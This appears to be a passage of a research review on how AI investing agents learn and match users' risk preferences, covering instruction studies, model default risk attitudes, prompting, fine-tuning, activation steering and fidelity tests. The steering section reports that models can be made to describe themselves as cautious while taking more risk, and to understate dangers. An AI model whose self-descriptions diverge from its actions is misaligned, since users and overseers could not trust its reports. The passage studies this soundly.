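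Before the second round, each person decided whether an agent should use their choices or their instruction. Excluding ties, 56% picked the agent that turned out to be more accurate for them, which is not significantly better than chance. With about 195 people, the result is compatible with a true figure anywhere from 49% to 63%. If luck largely determined which agent was more accurate, nobody could have predicted it well, so the result doesn't necessarily show poor self-knowledge.

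People who picked the agent based on their instruction expected it, on average, to do better, but it did worse. Those who picked the agent based on their choices were right that it would do better but greatly overestimated the difference. So a user's confidence in her instruction is a poor reason for an agent to rely on it. Testing which agent works better for each user isn't practical either. If the real difference for a user is as small as the average one, detecting it would take about 200 disagreements between the agents, or about 800 questions. A developer would do better to collect a few choices from everyone.

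### How high a match rate could go

No agent can match a person's choices 100% of the time if the person doesn't always choose the same way. Agranov and Ortoleva asked participants the same questions three times, spaced apart, and 90% changed their answer to at least one. Nearly all the changes were on hard questions. Ellis and Huang took four of their five hard first-round questions from this experiment.

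A follow-up allows a rough estimate of the ceiling. Agranov and Ortoleva asked one hard question three times in a row, for ten times the money, and half the participants did not give the same answer each time. If someone picks her favourite option with probability q, independently each time, then:

chance of mixed answers = 3q(1 − q)

This equals one half when q is about 0.79, so an agent that knew her favourite for certain would be right 79% of the time. If that applied to all 11 of Ellis and Huang's harder questions, and the easy ones were perfectly predictable, the highest achievable accuracy would be about 82%. An instruction would then close about a third of the gap between 65% and that maximum, and 13 choices would close about half.

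The true ceiling could be several points higher or lower. Most of the people who changed their answers said they did so on purpose, often to spread their bets, so their answers were not independent. People also vary in how consistent they are, which would lower the ceiling. Ellis and Huang could have measured the ceiling directly by repeating some of their second-round questions.

The second round also closely resembled the first, which favoured Data-AI. One easy question and one hard question were repeated at ten times the stakes, and most of the others were slight variations on earlier ones. Instructions should be most useful for decisions unlike any the user has faced before. An agent can apply "Never risk the rent money" to a lottery, a loan or a non-refundable holiday, but it can't learn anything about the rent from 13 lottery choices. On the other hand, these participants were paid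 to write their instructions and had their own choices in front of them, and a user in a hurry will probably write something worse.

Users also wouldn't always want the agent to match their own choices. If someone instructs her agent to take whichever lottery pays more on average, and then twice takes the sure payment herself, Prompt-AI scores lower for following the instruction, even if her two choices were lapses. The researchers would have had to show her the conflict and ask which answer she stood by to find out whether they were.

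### The same goal, different writers

People in the lottery experiment wanted different things, so it is hard to tell a bad instruction from an unusual preference. Imas, Lee and Misra avoided this problem in *Agentic Interactions* (2026) by giving every participant the same goal. They wrote instructions for agents that would haggle over a used car. Without a deal, the seller would trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer would pay a dealer $22,000, so a deal left $4,000 to divide. Participants earned larger bonuses when their agents won more of this money. They could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting their instructions.

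The text of the instructions accounted for about 63% of the variation in results, and the writers' measured characteristics for about 17%. Results varied at least as much as when people negotiated in person, even though everyone wanted the same thing and each agent had no information about its user beyond what she had written. Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's goal "machine fluency". In notes on a talk by Imas, also titled *Agentic Interactions*, Bronevetsky (2026) says that weak instructions set strict limits, such as a maximum price, while strong ones explain the overall goal and strategy.

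The study is about bargaining skill, but it suggests a problem with written risk instructions. Two users with the same savings and the same ρ could get very different portfolios because one of them writes better. If the agent asked both to make the same few choices, their writing would matter much less. At least for a product with millions of users, this is a stronger reason to prefer choices than their three-point advantage in accuracy.

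Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found that instructions mattered less. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for under ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their answers became the instructions for agents that traded real belongings without checking back with them. Employees who had asked for aggressive bargaining did not get significantly better prices. But an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 sold the same item for $2.68 more than one using the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, in a market where the median price was $12. Imas and colleagues, by contrast, found that changing the model made little difference.

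The two findings about instructions can be reconciled because they measure different things. Anthropic tested only the tone of instructions, on a small group, while Imas and colleagues' 63% covers everything in the text, including any price limits. Similarly, asking an agent to "be careful" with money may have little effect, while telling it the largest loss the user can accept could have a large effect.

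One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had judged his taste correctly but didn't know he had the snowboard. An agent with no record of a user's other investments could similarly use her savings to buy more of what she already holds.

### Interviews and drafts for approval

A longer interview might fill such gaps. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults about their lives for around two hours each, and combined the interviews with the participants' answers to standard surveys. A language model then predicted how each person would answer other questions. For social and political attitudes, its accuracy rose from 60.4% with basic demographic facts to 72.8% with the interview and surveys. When people answered the same questions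 two weeks apart, their answers agreed 79.5% of the time.

The extra information did not help with choices that involved real money. In five economic games, the average error was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with all the information. When people played twice, their own choices differed by 0.21 on average. The games measured generosity, trust and cooperation, so an interview might work better for lotteries. But self-reports predict choices in lottery tasks poorly, so a developer should test an interview against actual choices before relying on it.

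An agent can also draft a description of the user and ask her to correct it. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026) tested this with 12 people in the UK, using questions about household energy. An AI wrote a description of each person from their survey answers. In an interview of about an hour, the participants corrected the description, compared the agent's answers to three scenarios with their own, and revised the description where the answers differed. Afterwards, 10 of the 12 strongly agreed that the agent represented their preferences well.

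The agents matched their users much less well on new scenarios, with agreement ranging from complete for some people to almost none for others. They never chose "neither", though users sometimes did, and they gave strong opinions more often. One scenario proposed charging electric cars more slowly when renewable power was low. Whenever an agent and its user took opposite sides, the agent supported the idea and the user opposed it. The interviews hadn't covered cars, so the agents relied on general values, while the users were thinking about needing the car in an emergency.

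The study had only 12 participants and an unfamiliar subject, so some of the mismatch may come from users changing their minds. Fell's warning still applies to risk: taking part in the drafting can make people trust an agent more than its accuracy justifies. A user might approve "You are comfortable with moderate risk for good long-term returns" because it sounds sensible and leaves out how much she could lose. She would learn more from seeing that this sentence would lead the agent to accept an even chance of turning her $100,000 into $80,000 or $130,000.

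Users may also want to approve particular actions, whatever description they have accepted. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used an AI agent for everyday tasks. The students most wanted the agent to ask first when it was sending an email to a professor, at 4.65 on a scale from 1 to 5. They regretted actions the agent took without a preview, even when they rated the result a success. An investor could likewise regret a profitable trade that her agent made without showing it to her first.

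The most promising design combines these methods. The agent asks the user to make a few choices, drafts an instruction from them, and then shows her what it would do in several new cases so that she can correct both the decisions and the wording. Ellis and Huang tested the drafting step, but the people described in Claude's instructions had no chance to edit them. The agent would also need new cases after every correction, because a correction may not apply even to a similar case. One of Fell's participants opposed a special energy tariff for poorer households during the interview, and the researcher added this to the participant's description. When the next survey asked about a similar tariff, the agent opposed it, but the participant was neutral.

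## Language models' own risk attitudes and methods of changing them

An instruction such as "invest my savings sensibly" doesn't specify how much risk to take, so the agent's language model has to choose, and different models choose differently. In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) asked models whether to take a 1% chance of $10 million or a sure $30,000. xAI's Grok 4.20 recommended the gamble, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the sure money. A user who switches assistants may therefore get a different level of risk without asking for it.

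### Default attitudes

Fish and colleagues tested 54 models, which six companies released between January 2025 and July 2026, and 547 people in the US and UK. They used three kinds of measure:

- Surveys. Models and people answered the DOSPERT questionnaire, and the models also answered 53 other questions about risk.
- Lotteries. Models and people chose between gambles and sure amounts.
- Dilemmas. These were real problems that people had written down, such as whether to pay for retraining in a new career. The models and 293 of the people wrote advice, and another model judged which of two pieces of advice was riskier. The models and the other 254 people also rated a bold answer from Grok 4.20 against a cautious one from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

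The researchers dropped 25 models that did poorly on basic questions about risk or gave inconsistent answers. The remaining 29 averaged 2.67 on DOSPERT's seven-point scale, compared with 3.03 for people. Their scores ran from 2.06 to 3.34, and people's from 1.50 to 5.40. If people's scores follow a bell curve, about a third of people are more willing to take risks than any of these models, and about 9% are more cautious than all of them. A developer can't match these users' risk tolerance just by choosing a different model.

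Survey scores predicted which advice both models and people preferred, but they predicted how risky the advice they gave was only for models. Lottery scores predicted neither for either group. Five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, loosely fitted the survey pattern.

People's survey scores explained only 1.7% of the variation in which advice they preferred, compared with 28% for models. Part of the difference arises because each person rated advice on only two dilemmas, while each model rated advice on 508. Even so, an agent that gave its user all 30 DOSPERT questions would learn very little about which of two answers she would prefer.

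*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) describes risk attitude as a stable, measurable property of current models, based on tests that included medical triage and investment tasks. But a developer shouldn't rely on one measure of it. Fish and colleagues found that most Claude models were among the bolder models on DOSPERT but among the more cautious in lotteries with large prizes. The results were similar when they used only DOSPERT's financial questions.

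### Why small lotteries don't work on models

The standard lotteries offered a choice between a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of $10 and a sure amount from $0 to $10. Models often calculated which option paid more on average and picked it. Fourteen of the 29 models got exactly the score that this rule produces, and the models' scores varied only a tenth as much as people's.

Picking the option with the higher average payoff isn't a mistake in small bets. For a user with $100,000 and a ρ of 3, the risk in a 50% chance of $10 lowers its value by less than a tenth of a cent from its $5 average. Rabin's argument implies that a model that picks the higher average in such bets could have nearly any attitude to larger risks.

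The models began to differ when Fish and colleagues raised the prizes to $1,000 or more. On average, Claude Opus 5 valued these gambles at 43% below their average payoff, Grok 4.20 at 13% below and Grok 4.3 at 5% below. These valuations didn't predict how risky a model's advice on the dilemmas was either. But the dilemmas covered many kinds of life decisions, so how a model values large gambles might still predict how it invests as an agent.

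### Whose attitude the advice follows

A model might give bold advice because its default attitude is bold, or because it guesses that the user wants to hear it. To separate these explanations, Fish and colleagues had each of the 29 models answer 508 dilemmas three times. They then used the resulting 44,196 responses to estimate how the advice depended on two DOSPERT scores:

chance of recommending the riskier option = 0.233 + 0.051 × model's score + 0.032 × user's score

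The standard errors are 0.023 for the model's coefficient and 0.024 for the user's, so only the model's differs reliably from zero. The model's effect is small. For a user with an average score, the equation predicts that the most cautious model recommends the riskier option about 44% of the time and the boldest model 50%.

The models received only the user's description of the dilemma, not her score, so the regression measures whether they pick up her attitude to risk from the way she writes and lean towards it. It doesn't test whether they would follow a stated risk tolerance.

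The result also doesn't show that the user's attitude has no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the user's coefficient runs from about −0.015 to 0.079, which includes the model's coefficient of 0.051. Users also differ more than models do. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that a typical difference between users (one standard deviation) changes the chance of risky advice by 2.3 percentage points, while a typical difference between models changes it by 1.6. The 44,196 responses make the result look more precise than it is, because they come from only 29 models and 254 users.

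A model's default risk attitude probably affects its advice when the user hasn't stated her own, much as Canadian financial advisers' own portfolios predicted their clients' portfolios. A developer should put the user's risk tolerance in the prompt instead of expecting the model to infer it from the problem she describes.

### Assigning a profile in the prompt

The cheapest way to set a model's attitude is to describe an investor and tell the model to answer as that person. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, tried this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, all of them now old models. They opened the prompt with a line such as "Suppose you are a risk-averse individual", asked the seven questions of a Charles Schwab investor questionnaire one by one, and repeated this 100 times for each profile. Five of the questions give a risk score:

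| Profile in the prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual investor (default) | 24.7 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| Risk-averse | 11.4 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| Risk-neutral | 21.7 | 17.9 | 21.8 |
| Risk-seeking | 39.0 | 34.0 | 38.5 |
| In their 20s | 29.9 | 24.1 | 23.3 |
| In their 50s | 19.9 | 21.1 | 15.2 |
| Below-average wealth | 13.2 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Above-average wealth | 29.6 | 31.0 | 30.8 |
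| No investing experience | 9.6 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

The three risk labels moved every model in the right direction, but they also changed answers to the other two questions, which ask when the investor will need the money. GPT-4o's time horizon score fell from 16.9 to 12.3 with the risk-averse label, and Gemini's fell from 18 to 10 with the risk-seeking label. A user who asked GPT-4o only for less risk might therefore get a portfolio designed for someone who needs the money sooner.

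Labels such as "cautious" and "aggressive" are also an imprecise way to set a model's risk attitude. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave small open models the Grable and Lytton questionnaire. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 22.7 with a neutral prompt, 15.9 with a cautious one and 44.6 with an aggressive one. The prompts moved the score in the intended direction but didn't control how far it moved, so a developer couldn't use them to give a model a ρ of 2 instead of 3.

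Wang and colleagues also found that putting example choices in the prompt gave unstable results. Ellis and Huang had more success with 13 real choices from each user, but they used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, which are far more capable models. The instability may therefore be due to small models rather than the method. Ellis and Huang's experiment is also a better guide to how current models respond to written instructions, although it didn't test one-line labels.

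A questionnaire score doesn't show what an agent will do. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B in a game where it chose among nine locations. Locations further out held more food but carried a higher risk of predator attack. Before playing, the model received a short persona stating an attitude to risk and an intention to seek or avoid it.

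| Player | Average location (1–9) | Share of turns ending in an attack |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.9 | 33% |
| Llama, no persona | 4.3 | 24% |
| Llama, risk-averse persona | 3.1 | 15% |
| Llama, neutral persona | 4.5 | 27% |
| Llama, risky persona | 7.2 | 58% |

A short persona can therefore change behaviour a great deal. Okada and colleagues warn that seemingly minor changes in wording could lead to excessive risk. Their experiment doesn't show how easily this could happen by accident, because they tried eight versions and deliberately kept three that were far apart. A developer who adds "confident investor" to a prompt to improve its tone should still check whether the agent's trades change.

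### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The new attitude then remains in the model without a prompt. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, used it to make a model's choices fit whichever persona it was playing. They worked with Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, two small open models, in three steps:

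1. Label. The model classifies 400 invented people as risk-seeking, risk-neutral or risk-averse from short descriptions.
2. Pair. The researchers match each person with one statement that fits the label, such as "It feels thrilling to place risky bets or gambles", and one that doesn't.
3. Train. An algorithm called direct preference optimisation makes the fitting statement more likely and the other one less likely.

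Liu and colleagues then had the models choose between gambles and sure amounts on behalf of new personas. They summarised the choices with prospect theory, which values a gain of x at x^α and a loss of x at −λx^β. A higher λ gives losses more weight.

Training moved the estimates in the intended direction for every type of persona, but not nearly far enough. For cautious personas, such as a 40-year-old accountant who avoids speculative investments, Llama's λ rose from 0.32 to 0.55. With the other fitted values (α = 1.21 and β = 1.12), winning $44 is worth about 98 and losing $100 about −97. The trained model would therefore accept an even chance of winning $44 or losing $100 on the accountant's behalf, although any risk-averse person would require a possible win of more than $100. Before training, it would have accepted the bet for a possible win of $36. OLMo was close to risk neutral for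 these personas before and after training.

The training statements describe attitudes, and a model can learn to describe an attitude without learning to choose accordingly. Wang and colleagues trained on choices instead. They picked a target utility function, generated random pairs of lotteries, calculated which lottery in each pair had the higher expected utility, and trained the model to pick it. They found this more stable and effective than prompts or examples. In a product, the developer would base the function on a survey of the user.

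The developer would also have to check that a formula describes the model's choices at all. Wang and colleagues tried many utility functions on each untrained model. The best one predicted 94% of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's choices. For a small DeepSeek reasoning model, the best one predicted only 60%, where guessing would get 50%, so a value of ρ fitted to that model would mean very little.

Neither study covers a current large model. Training a separate version for every user would also be expensive, so fine-tuning is better for offering a few fixed risk settings than for adapting an agent to each person.

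### Steering a model's activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces thousands of numbers called activations. Steering means adding a fixed pattern to these numbers while the model answers, which changes its output without retraining. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, did this with Google's Gemma 2 9B:

1. The researchers offered the model two gambles, kept the one it chose and replaced the other at random. After 3,000 such choices, they had a map of which gambles it favoured.
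2. They recorded the model's activations as it considered each gamble, and used regression to find the pattern that went with the favoured ones.
3. They added this pattern to the activations during new questions, multiplied by a positive number for more risk or a negative number for less.

Steering changed how often the model chose the risky option in four test gambles, such as an 80% chance of $4,000 against a sure $3,000. A pattern based on words like "danger" and "safety" had little effect. But the reported results are for the layer that worked best on those same four gambles, which probably makes the method look more effective than it would be on new ones.

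Steering also changed the model's ratings of how dangerous 150 everyday risks are. With the positive setting, the model described stealing a cable TV connection as "a slightly more minor offense" than some other thefts. A bold user wants an agent that accepts more risk but still describes it accurately. If steering also makes the agent understate risks, she can't rely on its description of what could go wrong.

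Later studies show that the method can be unreliable. In *Representation Without Control* (2026), researchers steered a Gemma model along a pattern that distinguished settled gains and losses from those still on paper. The model's average bet rose slightly whether they added or subtracted the pattern, and the median bet didn't change. This doesn't refute Zhu and colleagues' result, which came from a different pattern, but it shows that a pattern linked to risk doesn't necessarily control how much risk a model takes. Stronger steering isn't a dependable remedy, because across 50 behaviours in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025), the targeted trait grew with steering strength up to a point and then weakened.

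*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of finding a pattern, using four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, including the newer OLMo 3 and Ministral 3. The study measured both questionnaire answers and behaviour in two risk-taking games. A result counted only if it was much larger than the effect of random patterns.

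| Source of the pattern | Changed questionnaire answers | Changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person or personality | 31 of 40 tests | 0 of 40 tests |
| The model's own choices in a game | Weakly and inconsistently | 16 of 16 tests |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 24 of 32 tests | 11 of 16 tests |

Patterns from a model's own choices kept only 7% of their effect in the other game. The instructions seemed to change both answers and behaviour, but removing cues such as "choose larger quantities" left only 32% of their effect on behaviour. Combining patterns could make a model describe itself as cautious while it took more risk.

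These results may differ from Fish and colleagues' finding that surveys predict advice because Fish and colleagues compared different models at their default settings, while Kocielnik and colleagues changed the settings of a single model. A bold survey score may be a fair sign that an unmodified model will give bold advice, but useless after a developer has steered the model. Kocielnik and colleagues also found a similar ordering of methods when they used prompts, which gives reason to doubt the questionnaire results for investor profiles. Okada's personas may have changed behaviour because they included an intention to take or avoid risk as well as a general attitude.

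Steering also requires access to a model's internal workings. The maker of a closed model such as Claude could steer it, but a brokerage firm that pays to use the model couldn't.

### Stereotypes from age, sex and wealth

Facts about a user can change the risk attitude a model expresses, even when the prompt doesn't state her risk tolerance. With Cho and colleagues' profiles, all three models gave lower risk scores for "no investing experience" than for "risk-averse". This is partly because the questionnaire awards points for knowledge and for having owned shares. But the "no investing experience" label also changed answers to the question about willingness to take risk, even though a beginner may be willing to take it.

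Below-average wealth had nearly the same effect as the risk-averse label. An agent may be right to invest cautiously for a poorer user if she can't afford a loss, but the reason is her risk capacity, which the agent should record separately from her risk tolerance.

Liu and colleagues' models strongly stereotyped men's and women's risk attitudes. Llama 3 8B classified 94.5% of the invented women as risk-averse but only 24.5% of the men, and the figures for OLMo 2 7B were 90% and 16%. Liu and colleagues treat this as agreement with research showing that women are more cautious on average, but the German household survey found a far smaller difference. Because the fine-tuning method uses the model's labels as correct answers, an agent trained with it would learn the exaggerated difference.

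Predictions of risk tolerance based on demographics can also be too cautious for everyone. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well GPT-4o and o1-mini could predict the lottery choices of 1,307 people in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing, using each person's age, sex, education, income and city. Both models predicted more cautious choices than people had made, although o1-mini came closer. For Hong Kong and Nanjing, predictions were worse when the prompts were in Chinese than when they were in English. An agent that relied on such predictions could take different amounts of risk for the same user depending on which language she wrote in.

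### Safety training and caution

Developers train models to be harmless, helpful and honest, and this may make them more cautious with money. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, fine-tuned a version of the open model Mistral 7B on about 135 short examples of such conduct. Before and after fine-tuning, they asked the model how much of $10 it would put into a gamble that was equally likely to double the money or lose it all. The average answer fell from $6.98 to $1.82. The fine-tuned model still invested less than the original when both were instructed to be risk-loving.

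Ouyang and colleagues warn that such training could cause severe underinvestment. The $10 question is poor evidence for this, because the gamble gains nothing on average, so a risk-averse investor should put nothing into it and even $1.82 is too much. Their comparison of shares with government bonds is more relevant. When given returns from non-recession periods, the original model put 54% into shares and the fine-tuned one put in 35%. Investing only 35% would hurt a bold user who is saving for decades, but it could be right for a cautious one.

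Later evidence gives less reason to worry that training makes models ignore instructions. Wang and colleagues compared two models before and after their developers trained them to follow instructions. By default, the trained versions were slightly more cautious, scoring 2 to 4 points lower on the Grable and Lytton scale. But their scores differed more between aggressive and cautious prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, that gap grew from 10 points to 27. However, this training differs from Ouyang and colleagues' ethical fine-tuning, and the scores come from a questionnaire.

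Many newer models are still somewhat cautious by default. The 29 models Fish and colleagues tested were slightly more risk averse than people, and Llama 3.3 70B without a persona played more safely than the human players in Okada and colleagues' study. Neither study shows whether safety training is the cause. Claude models, whose developer trains them to be harmless, were among those more willing to take risks in Fish and colleagues' surveys and dilemmas, so such training doesn't necessarily make a model cautious in everything.

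## Tests of fidelity with simulated and recorded clients

After setting an agent's attitude to risk by prompting or training, a developer still has to check its fidelity, meaning how closely its risky decisions match those its user would make or endorse. Tests with live participants produce match rates, but people change their answers, so nobody knows exactly which choices were right for them. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing a client. If they set her ρ and her β (disappointment aversion), they can calculate what she would want in any situation and measure how far the agent's choices depart from that.

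### Simulate, recommend, evaluate

Kim and colleagues call their version of this method Simulate-Recommend-Evaluate.

1. Simulate. A client has a budget of 100 to spend on units of two assets. A coin toss decides which asset pays out, and the other pays nothing. Prices vary at random between 1 and 10 per unit. A program calculates the client's best purchase at each pair of prices and records up to 125 of these choices.
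2. Recommend. A language model receives the prices and purchases, but not ρ, β or the formula behind them. It then recommends purchases at 25 new pairs of prices.
3. Evaluate. The researchers compare the recommendations with the client's true best purchases.

A client who dislikes disappointment buys equal numbers of both assets when the prices are close. Once the dearer asset costs more than 1 + β times as much as the cheaper one, her best purchase follows this rule:

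units of cheaper ÷ units of dearer = [price ratio ÷ (1 + β)]^(1/ρ)

For example, a client might have ρ = 0.45 and β = 0.1, which are close to the medians for real people. At prices of 2 and 5, a ratio of 2.5, she would buy 6.2 times as many units of the cheaper asset (35.6 units against 5.7).

Kim and colleagues score the recommendations in several ways. Distance is the straight-line gap between the recommended purchase y and the best purchase x, as a share of the size of x. Welfare loss is the share of the client's utility that she would give up by following the advice:

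distance = ‖y − x‖ ÷ ‖x‖

welfare loss = |U(x) − U(y)| ÷ |U(x)|

If each unit pays $1, four possible recommendations to this client compare as follows:

| Recommendation at prices of 2 and 5 | Distance | Welfare loss | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35.6 cheaper, 5.7 dearer (her best) | 0% | 0% | $17.12 |
| 34.0 cheaper, 6.4 dearer | 5% | 0.1% | $17.10 |
| 14.3 of each | 64% | 12% | $14.29 |
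| 50 cheaper, none dearer | 43% | 18% | $12.98 |

The last two rows show why one measure isn't enough. Buying only the cheaper asset is nearer to her best purchase than buying equal numbers of both, but she would like it less because it leaves her with nothing half the time. The welfare percentages also depend on the utility scale's zero point, which is arbitrary. A developer could avoid this by reporting the loss in certainty equivalents.

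In parameter recovery, the researchers find the values of ρ and β that best explain the model's 25 recommendations and compare them with the client's actual values. This can show whether the model misjudges her general caution or her dislike of disappointment.

### What the models learned

Without any choices to learn from, GPT-5 recommended whatever paid most on average, as in the last row of the table. For the client with ρ = 0.45 and β = 0.1, its average distance was below 5% after five choices and no lower after 125.

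GPT-5 did less well on parameter recovery. With more choices, the ρ implied by its advice moved towards the true 0.45, but the implied β stayed near zero. This mistake is nearly harmless for this client, because at prices of 2 and 5, advice that gets ρ right and ignores β costs her about 3 cents. The same advice would lose a client with the same ρ and a β of 0.9 about 10% of the value of her best purchase, although GPT-5 did learn something about clients this averse to disappointment.

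GPT-5 did much worse with some bold clients. One had a ρ of 0.2 and a β of 0.1, so at prices of 2 and 5 she would want 48 units of the cheaper asset and less than one of the more expensive one. After 25 choices, GPT-5's advice looked like the reverse of what she wanted, favouring the more expensive asset. After 125 choices, it recommended roughly equal numbers of both assets at every price. At prices of 2 and 5, buying equal numbers is worth $14.29 to her, while her best purchase is worth about $19.98.

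Kim and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. For most types of client, Gemini's advice was no better after 125 choices than after five, and often worse, but it improved for clients who were strongly averse to disappointment. Claude learned most broadly, improving its advice for most types of client and recovering both ρ and β. Newer models have replaced all three, so the ranking matters less than the finding that models can differ this much on the same data.

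### Is the fault in the model or the data?

A poor result could mean that the choices didn't contain enough information. To check, Kim and colleagues gave the same choices to three standard statistical learners. The simplest, k-nearest neighbours, averages the purchases a client made at the most similar prices. The others were random forests, which average many decision trees, and support vector regression, which fits a smooth curve. All three made better recommendations with 125 choices than with five for almost every type of client. If simple methods can learn a client's preferences from these choices, a language model that can't is failing to use information the choices contain.

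The algebra supports this conclusion. Taking logarithms of the client's purchasing rule gives:

ln(ratio of units) = [ln(price ratio) − ln(1 + β)] ÷ ρ

The client with ρ = 0.45 and β = 0.1 buys 6.2 times as many units of the cheaper asset at a price ratio of 2.5, and 17.6 times as many at a ratio of 4. These two choices give two equations whose only solution is her true ρ and β. Neither GPT-5 nor the statistical learners had the formula behind these equations, so its absence doesn't excuse GPT-5's performance.

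Kim and colleagues mostly compare how much each learner improves, by dividing its error after 125 choices by its error after five. A learner that starts badly can improve a lot and still end up less accurate than one that started well. The statistical learners had trouble recovering some parameters. Random forests struggled when β was between 0 and 0.3, a range that includes the typical client, and support vector regression's estimates of β became up to 11 times worse for some clients who enjoy long shots.

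Simulated clients are also easier to learn from than people because they are perfectly consistent, but a similar gap appears with real choices. On four datasets in *Agentic-Priors* (2026), language models that read people's recorded choices in a prompt fell behind statistical learners given the same choices, by up to 17 percentage points. On the other datasets, the language models improved about as fast as the statistical learners but started lower. A developer could therefore use a statistical method to estimate the user's risk attitude and the language model to talk to her.

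### Recorded investors

Records of real people allow a different test, in which a model predicts what each person did next. *Are LLMs Good Financial User Simulators?* (He, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) reports such a test with 80 volunteers who traded with virtual money at real market prices. A follow-up, *Beyond Behavioral Accuracy* (He, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026), uses the same 80 people and the same 1,239 predictions, and adds two models and the participants' own ratings. The two papers therefore count as one experiment.

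At each market close, a model received a participant's profile, holdings, recent trades and activity in the app, along with market news. It predicted whether they would trade the next day, whether they would buy, sell or do both, and which assets they would choose. Participants traded on about a quarter of the days.

| Method | Days predicted correctly | Share of trading days it caught |
|---|---|---|
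| Always predict no trade | 75.2% | 0% |
| Predict a trade if she traded the day before | 79.8% | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.2% | 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.1% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.6% | 77% |

The rule that repeats the previous day's activity scored 79.82%, and none of the seven models beat it. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, trailed by eight days out of 1,239, a difference small enough to call a tie. But the rule takes one line of code and uses no information about the participant's goals, holdings or attitude to risk.

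The models probably relied on much the same pattern. When He and colleagues removed recent trades from the prompt, accuracy fell by 23 percentage points, while removing any other kind of information changed it by at most 1.4. (The September paper attributes these results to GPT-5.6 Luna and the October paper attributes identical figures to GPT-5.6 Sol, so one of the labels is presumably wrong.)

Predictions about the trades themselves were worse. On days when people traded, the best model was right 129 times out of 307 about whether they would buy, sell or do both, while always answering "both" would have been right 127 times. Given five guesses at which assets a participant would buy, no model got at least one right on more than 41% of buying days.

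Similarly accurate predictions could also produce very different errors in portfolio returns. The models predicted two participants' trading days about equally well, with scores of 0.65 and 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect. He and colleagues then calculated what each portfolio would have earned if the participant had made the predicted trades. One participant gained 1.7%, while the simulated portfolio gained 3.5%. The other gained 11.0%, while her simulated portfolio lost 8.4%. The researchers picked these cases and used later records to set the sizes of the simulated trades, so the cases don't show how often such gaps occur.

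Whether somebody trades tomorrow is also a poor measure of risk tolerance. A person who moves money between two bond funds every day takes much less risk than one who bought a single technology share and never sold it. To test fidelity to a risk attitude, the researchers would have to compare the riskiness of the real and predicted portfolios, for example by their largest likely loss.

### Copying choices or serving preferences

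Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Conv-FinRe*, tried to separate good advice from imitation of a user's choices. Ten people repeatedly chose among ten American stocks in a simulation. The researchers used inverse optimisation to estimate how much each person disliked volatility and large falls, and ranked the stocks by how well they suited those preferences. They scored each model against this ranking and on whether it put the person's actual choice first.

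Models that did well on one score often did poorly on the other. Llama 3.3 70B matched the inferred preferences most closely, scoring 0.97 (1 is perfect and random guessing gets 0.73), but it ranked the person's actual choice first only 36% of the time. XuanYuan3, a model specialised in finance, scored 0.92 on inferred preferences and ranked the actual choice first 54% of the time.

Llama may have scored highly simply by recommending stocks that had recently risen. Its rankings agreed almost as closely with a list of the previous week's biggest gainers (0.73) as with the users' inferred preferences (0.74), and much less with a ranking by risk alone (0.17). The imitation and preference scores also aren't independent, because the researchers inferred each person's preferences from the same choices they used to test imitation.

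### A test protocol

No single test is enough to establish fidelity, but a developer could combine seven that catch different failures:

| Test | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| Identical tasks for opposite clients | The agent applies its own risk attitude or exaggerates the client's |
| A new kind of decision | It has learned a habit, such as "buys bonds", instead of an attitude to risk |
| Larger stakes | It becomes bolder or more cautious than the client as the sums grow |
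| The same client asked twice | It treats a passing answer as a lasting preference |
| Separate results for each client type | A good average hides people it serves badly |
| Trivial baselines | Its score is high only because the task is easy |
| Approval after the fact | It copies choices that the client regards as mistakes |

**Opposite clients.** Suppose three agents advise two clients, whose correct shares in stocks come from the earlier formula for dividing money between cash and shares:

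| | Client with ρ = 2.5 | Client with ρ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct share in stocks | 50% | 25% |
| Insensitive agent | 38% | 37% |
| Bold agent | 70% | 45% |
| Overreacting agent | 65% | 10% |

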